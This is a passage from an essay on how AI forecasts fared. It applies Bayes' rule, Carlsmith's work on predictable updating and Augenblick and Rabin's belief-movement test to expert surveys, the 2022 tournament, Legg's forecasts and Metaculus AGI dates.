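Part of the error came from an outdated baseline. The survey listed current revenue as $4.7 billion, using an August figure for OpenAI, when the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low. Respondents underestimated how much customers would pay for the models even though they correctly forecast how good the models would be at very hard mathematics.

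They overestimated public concern, however, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than a forecast of 50% on each would have scored.

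Part of the problem is that the tests are simpler than real work. RE-Bench is meant to measure how well AI can do AI research, but its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real researchers work with millions of lines of code and many experiments at once. A system can therefore outscore the human expert on RE-Bench and still be unable to replace one. Epoch AI quotes the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel's observation that models are getting more impressive at the rate optimists expect, but more useful only at the rate sceptics expect. The revenue figures do not fit this pattern.

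ChatGPT shows how loosely benchmark scores can be connected to public success. OpenAI later reported that GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT, scored 70% on MMLU. The month before ChatGPT opened, Google had published a score of about 75% for Flan-PaLM, a model still little known to the public. Even a perfect forecast of the MMLU record for November 2022 would therefore have pointed to Google instead of OpenAI.

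## How far to change a forecast after a surprise

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave everyone who had forecast a date for human-level AI a reason to reconsider it. Some people hardly changed their dates, and others brought them forward by decades. A forecaster can work out how much to change her forecast with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence. But she has to estimate how probable the evidence was under each of the views she is choosing between, and few people had written down such estimates before the release.

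### Starting from 20%

Suppose that in 2019 a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI progress will be fast over the next decade and an 80% chance that it will be slow. She thinks a public chatbot will write fluent essays by the end of 2022 with probability 50% if progress is fast and 5% if it is slow. Overall, she gives the chatbot a probability of

$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14$$

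Fast progress accounts for 0.10 of the 0.14 probability that the chatbot appears, so if it does appear, her belief in fast progress should rise to 0.10/0.14, or 71%. Fast progress also accounts for 0.10 of the 0.86 probability that no chatbot appears, so if none does, her belief should fall to 0.10/0.86, or 12%.

The calculation is quicker with odds. Her starting odds on fast progress are 1:4. The chatbot is ten times as likely if progress is fast, so she multiplies by a likelihood ratio of 10 and gets 10:4. How astonished she feels doesn't affect the calculation. If she had given the chatbot a 5% chance under both views, its arrival would have amazed her but should have left her belief in fast progress at 20%.

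Before 2022 she has a 14% chance of ending up at 71% and an 86% chance of ending up at 12%. The average of the two, weighted by those chances, is 20%, which is where she began. This holds for any belief *H* and any possible evidence *E*:

$$P(E)\,P(H|E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(H|\text{not } E) = P(H \text{ and } E) + P(H \text{ and not } E) = P(H)$$

A forecaster should not expect her revisions, on average, to go in a known direction. If she expects next year's news, on average, to move her forecast to 30%, she already has grounds for 30% and should forecast that now.

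### Updates that people could have made earlier

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described people who break this rule. Many of them became more worried about AI each time a company released a better model, although they would have said beforehand that the models were going to improve. Carlsmith was writing about the risk of catastrophe, but the same rule applies to forecasts of when something will happen.

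He also corrects a common misreading by pointing out that a forecaster may know quite well which way her belief will probably move. The forecaster above is 86% sure that her belief will fall, but the likely fall is small and the unlikely rise is large, so the two cancel out on average.

The rule also limits the chance that a belief will grow by a given factor. If someone who now assigns an event probability *p* has a chance *q* of later assigning it *x* times *p*, her average future probability is at least *q* × *x* × *p*. That average must equal *p*, so *q* can't exceed 1/*x*. Someone who gives human-level AI by 2040 a 2% chance must therefore be at least 90% sure that she will never see evidence that raises her estimate to 20%. Many people who state very small probabilities would probably hesitate to claim that.

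Carlsmith used his own record as an example. In 2021 he estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of system would be built by then. Together these imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the systems exist. When he imagined standing in front of such a machine, he found he would be much more frightened than an 8% chance would suggest, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. By the 1/*x* rule, he should have thought an increase that large less likely than not.

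He explains that he had believed in rapid progress only in the abstract. He had seen the scaling laws and expected language models to improve quickly, yet part of him was still surprised when he first used one of the new ones. He suggests picturing the evidence in detail before it arrives, deciding what one would believe on seeing it, and working backwards to an estimate for today. In his example, a person is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be alarmingly clever, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Even if that person feels calm now, their estimate today should be 42%.

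The remedy would have helped in 2021. A forecaster might have given human-level AI by 2040 a 5% chance, but would have raised that to 30% after seeing a machine hold a decent conversation. If they also thought such a machine had a 50% chance of appearing within five years, their forecast should already have been at least 15%, which is half of 30%.

Some beliefs can rise predictably for a while. Katja Grace gave Carlsmith the example of a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the passengers start with an 8% chance of dying. A mile downstream, they will probably find no sign saying the river is safe, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. They will probably survive, but they will probably become more worried first. The predictable rise is only two percentage points, so a passenger who jumps to 50% when there is no sign has either learned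 something else or made a mistake earlier.

The main limit of this rule is that it assumes the old probability was sensible. Carlsmith warns against holding a new estimate down just to stay consistent with a careless old one, and recommends saying "oops". Someone who said "a few thousand years" in 2009 had no reason to keep their 2022 estimate close to that number.

Forecasters can revise repeatedly in the same direction without being careless. One of Carlsmith's readers pointed out that financial markets have seemed to misjudge interest rates in the same direction for years. Reasonable people can make such errors while learning about a trend that changes slowly, and the pattern looks predictable only afterwards.

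### Testing whether beliefs move too much

An outsider can sometimes tell that a person's beliefs are moving too much without knowing what the person saw. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that people who keep changing their minds should be getting more certain. They define uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50%, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in belief. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty:

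$$E\left[\sum_t (p_{t+1} - p_t)^2\right] = E\left[p_{\text{start}}(1-p_{\text{start}}) - p_{\text{end}}(1-p_{\text{end}})\right]$$

Their example uses two tosses of a fair coin. Before the first toss, the probability of two heads is 25%, and the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero, a movement of 0.25², or 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5², or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

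One of Carlsmith's readers did a similar calculation for someone whose forecast keeps moving between 20% and 30%. A Bayesian at 20% has at most a 2/3 chance of ever rising to 30%, and one at 30% has at most a 7/8 chance of ever falling back to 20%. The chance of making ten such round trips is therefore at most 0.5%.

In the test, people who overreact to news or forget what they knew before it show too much movement in their forecasts, while those who ignore news or cling to their first opinion show too little. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who answered nearly 300 questions on world politics between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% more movement than the gain in certainty justified. Forecasters who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others.

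That average may hide errors in both directions. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in experiments and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If AI forecasters do the same, they will shift their dates too much after routine product launches and too little after advances like GPT-3. The superforecasters' response to Minerva in 2022 fits the pattern of underreacting to strong evidence.

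It is harder to detect a forecaster who changes their forecasts too little than one who changes them too much. Augenblick and Rabin show that a single record of tiny changes can't prove that someone underreacts, because the decisive evidence may not have come yet.

### Weighing the 2022 tournament

The same method gives a weight to the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which both the experts and the superforecasters gave low probabilities to four AI results that happened. For each result, dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio. Using the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, the ratios are 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the Mathematical Olympiad. If the results were independent, the ratios would multiply:

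$$2.3 \times 3.5 \times 2.2 \times 3.7 \approx 65$$

Someone who had trusted the two groups' views of AI equally would now be 98% sure that the experts had the better one.

But the four results had the same cause, which was the rapid improvement of language models. Suppose, at the extreme, that a gold medal by 2025 would always have come with the other three results. Then the probability of all four is the probability of the medal, which the experts put at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. The ratio is 3.7, so the person who began by trusting both groups equally should be only 79% sure of the experts. The results are not quite that closely tied, since a model can be good at reading long stories and poor at geometry, but the right ratio is still much closer to 3.7 than to 65.

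The difference between the two ratios may matter less than it seems. Superforecasters also gave a 1% probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. A forecaster who trusts both groups equally averages these to 5%. With a ratio of 3.7 in the experts' favor she gets 7.3%, and with 65 she gets 8.9%. Even the exaggerated ratio can't take her above 9%, because it only compares the two groups' views, and both groups had called the medal very unlikely.

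Nor should the weight carry over to other subjects, since the superforecasters did better on climate technology.

### When the forecast event fails to happen

When a predicted event has not yet happened, that is also evidence, and it pushes the forecast date later. For example, the log-normal curve fitted to Shane Legg's 2009 post has its median near the start of 2027 and puts about 44% of the probability before the end of 2025. If human-level AI had not arrived by then, the remaining 56% would be scaled up to 100%. The new median would be the date by which the old curve reached 72%, which is the 44% already ruled out plus half of the remaining 56%. That date is 20.7 years after the start of 2010, or about 2031.

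Sixteen years without success moved his median back by only four years, because he had put little probability on success in most of those years. A forecaster who expected the same chance of success every year would have had to move her median back a full year for each year that passed.

Legg said in December 2025 that minimal AGI had a 50% chance by 2028. If that means the end of 2028, his old curve, corrected for AGI not having arrived yet, gives 34%. Moving from 34% to 50% requires a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, meaning evidence roughly twice as probable if AGI was coming by 2028 as if it was coming later. That is a modest requirement for a period that produced GPT-3, ChatGPT and gold medals at the Olympiad. By November 2026, when he said 65%, the corrected curve had dropped to 26%. The evidence since 2009 would then have to be about five times as probable if AGI was coming by 2028, which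 is a stronger but still reasonable claim.

So a forecast date can stay the same even when the belief behind it has changed a lot. But if minimal AGI is an easier target than the one in Legg's *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), the evidence accounts for less of that change.

### Metaculus's moving dates

Hundreds of people have publicly recorded how they revised their forecasts on the site Metaculus. In January 2020 it opened a question about when somebody would announce the first artificial general intelligence, and it later changed the question's title to refer to "weakly general" AI. Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, and his readers tracked the forecast date in the question's early years. The blog post *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022) gives forecast dates from the months around ChatGPT's release, and The Decoder's *Forecasting community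 Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* covers the following spring.

| When people looked | Median date for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 |
| August 2020, after GPT-3 | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| Early April 2022 | About 2042 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 |
| 19 April 2022 | November 2032 |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 |
| 9 December 2022, nine days after ChatGPT opened | October 2027 |
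| Spring 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 |

ChatGPT made surprisingly little difference to the crowd's forecast. The crowd had already brought its date forward by 13 years between April and June 2022, when Google published PaLM and DeepMind presented Gato. The date moved by less than a year and a half between early July and 9 December, and only part of that can be due to ChatGPT. These forecasters were reading research papers. The researchers in AI Impacts' surveys, some of whom had written such papers, reacted more slowly.

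The swing before that is harder to defend. The crowd's forecast moved 18 years earlier by August 2020, then 15 years later by October 2021. One of Leong's readers wondered whether people had been waiting for a GPT-4 that didn't come. That would justify moving the forecast later, but hardly by 15 years. Gwern Branwen looked at a similar rise and fall in the dates for a harder Metaculus question. He recalled that research in 2021 had gone much as believers in scaling expected, and he couldn't name anything that would explain the reversal around December.

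Augenblick and Rabin's test can't settle whether the crowd overreacted. They prove that an expected date, unlike a probability, can swing back and forth by any amount without violating Bayes' rule, because a small change in the chance of a very long wait can move the average a lot. To judge whether the swings were too large, one would need to know how spread out the forecasts were. Metaculus also reports a median, and the rule that beliefs should not change on average applies to probabilities and means but not necessarily to medians.

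The group of forecasters also changed. About 20 people had answered by early 2020 and 747 by the spring of 2023. The number rose from 284 to 354 in the month before Leong's post of 12 April 2022. If each person counted as one date and all 70 newcomers named early ones, the new median would be the date by which 38% of the old group had expected AI. The published date would therefore have moved even if nobody had changed their mind. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight, which strengthens the effect. The newcomers may have been better informed than the people already there, or alarmed by the same few blog posts, and we can't tell which from the published date.

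The recent drift to later dates seems odder, because it happened while models were exhausting one benchmark after another. Much of the explanation lies in the rules. Metaculus's *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* requires a single system to do four things:

- pass the kind of Turing test that would have won the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest;
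- score 90% on questions about what a pronoun refers to;
- beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from pictures of the pages;
- learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to visit all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

One of Leong's readers called the four tasks "already almost solved" in April 2022, but a forecaster could be very impressed by the models of 2026 and still expect a long wait before anyone demonstrates all four in one system. The Loebner contest has not taken place since 2019, and an AI company has little reason to spend money on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

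A forecast date can also move later just because time passes without the event, as Legg's did. In August 2025, the forecast on Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) had a lower quartile of January 2026, a median of April 2027 and an upper quartile of June 2030. Straight lines between these points give about a 36% chance of arrival by late July 2026. If no such system had arrived by then and nothing else had changed, the median should have moved about 27 months, to the middle of 2029. It moved only 16 months, to August 2028, which suggests that forecasters took the year's news as somewhat encouraging. The estimate is rough, since straight lines are a crude fit and many members don't come back to revise their forecasts. Still, the passage of time is enough to explain the later date, without any new doubts about AI.

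Metaculus's harder question, which requires robotic skills and a two-hour Turing test with a hostile examiner, supports this reading. Between the spring of 2023 and July 2026, its date moved one year later, from October 2031 to October 2032. But the dates fluctuate. At another point after August 2025, Metaculus listed September 2027 for the easier question and November 2030 for the harder one. Open Philanthropy also found that the site's crowd only narrowly beat chance in a tournament on AI progress, so a change of a year or so in its dates is weak evidence about AI.

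### Four proposed habits

Many people who missed the boom have concluded that they should simply have extended the trends. Legg recalled in 2009 that some people had told him in 1990, and others in 2000, that supercomputers couldn't keep improving exponentially for another decade. Both groups were wrong. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament also did no better than a program that extended the current trend.

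Extending the trend in past forecasts gives different dates depending on the line chosen. In the comments on Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), a reader plotted how the forecast date for the harder question had moved and found that it had come 5.5 years closer for every year that passed. Extending that line put the arrival of AGI on 9 October 2025. Using only forecasts made since the start of 2022 gave a steeper line and a date of 31 October 2023. Another reader objected that the forecast date had dropped steeply in early 2022 and stayed fairly flat afterwards, so the choice of a straight line had determined the answer.

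Extending the trend of a real quantity can mislead in the same way. One of Carlsmith's readers remembers an argument that circulated between about 2018 and 2021. OpenAI had reported that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. According to the argument, a single run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025 at that rate, so the growth had to stop, and an AI winter would follow unless AGI came first. The doubling time turned out to be more like six to ten months. Over seven years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies computation by about 27 million, while doubling every eight months multiplies it by about 1,400, which companies could afford. Todd expected the main drivers of progress to keep working through 2028 and has been right so far, but his figures for what the trend implied by the end of 2026 were too low. Extending a trend works best when the quantity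 is measured carefully, the forecast covers only a few doublings, and the forecaster checks whether anyone can pay for the next one.

Past errors are also a poor guide to future ones. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found weak signs that forecasters had been too optimistic about AI progress. Anyone who lowered their forecasts in 2021 to correct for this would have done even worse on MATH and MMLU in June 2022.

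Widening the range is the natural response to being badly wrong. Aaronson says he now feels an urge to become "even more radically uncertain", but he thought he was being radically uncertain in 2009 too, when he allowed only for very long waits. A forecaster therefore needs to widen the range on both sides, to include shorter waits as well as longer ones.

Doubling the spread of Legg's fitted curve on the logarithmic scale, while keeping its median, would stretch the central 90% to about 2015 to 2063, which might have satisfied Carl Shulman. But it would also cut the probability of arrival between 2025 and 2029 from 32% to 16%, so Legg would deserve half as much credit if he turns out to be right. The wider curve also shifts more if arrival hasn't happened by the end of 2025, with its median moving to 2036 rather than the original curve's 2031. Widening helps forecasters whose past ranges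 have missed too often, but it makes forecasts less useful when the ranges already contain the right share of outcomes.

Misha Belkin's account of the learning theory that misled his field suggests a different habit, in which a forecaster reserves some belief for the possibility that her whole model is wrong. Suppose that in 2022 she split 95% of her belief equally between the experts' view of AI and the superforecasters', and kept 5% for the possibility that both groups greatly underestimated the pace of progress. Suppose also that she thought a gold medal by 2025 had a 70% chance if they did. After the medal, Bayes' rule would give 47% to the experts' view, 13% to the superforecasters', and 40% to the possibility that had started at 5%. Without that 5%, she could only have shifted belief from one mistaken group to the other.

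However, the 70% comes from hindsight. In 2022 she had just as much reason to fear that both groups were too optimistic. If she had given half her reserve to that possibility, and a medal no chance under it, the share for faster progress would have ended at 25%. A reserve labelled only "something else" is even less useful, because it gives no probability to any particular event, so no event can raise or lower it. A reserve helps only when the forecaster writes down what she would expect to see if her model were wrong.

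The last proposal is to find the people who were right and ask what they would have predicted. This has some appeal because, in Todd's comparison of forecasts with 18 months of results, the leaders of AI companies came closest and were only a little too optimistic. He reckons that anyone who expected what they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

Company leaders know what their laboratories have already built, so their promises for the next six months partly describe existing work and are weaker evidence of how well they can judge the 2030s. Elon Musk also led a company when he wrongly promised a million robotaxis by 2020. Daniel Kokotajlo is a fairer test, because he wrote his excellent 2021 scenario as an outsider. Someone who then adopted his next scenario in full would have expected about 50% more progress in 2025 than occurred. They would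 still have done much better than someone who copied the superforecasters, and about as well as one should expect from following a person with real insight and ordinary luck.

Forecasters who defer to other people also have to decide how to combine those people's estimates. Aaronson, half joking, once estimated a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by taking the geometric mean of the 50% that his most worried friends might accept and the 0.1% that his other friends might. The ordinary average of the same two numbers is 25%, so the choice of average alone could have changed his forecast more than tenfold.
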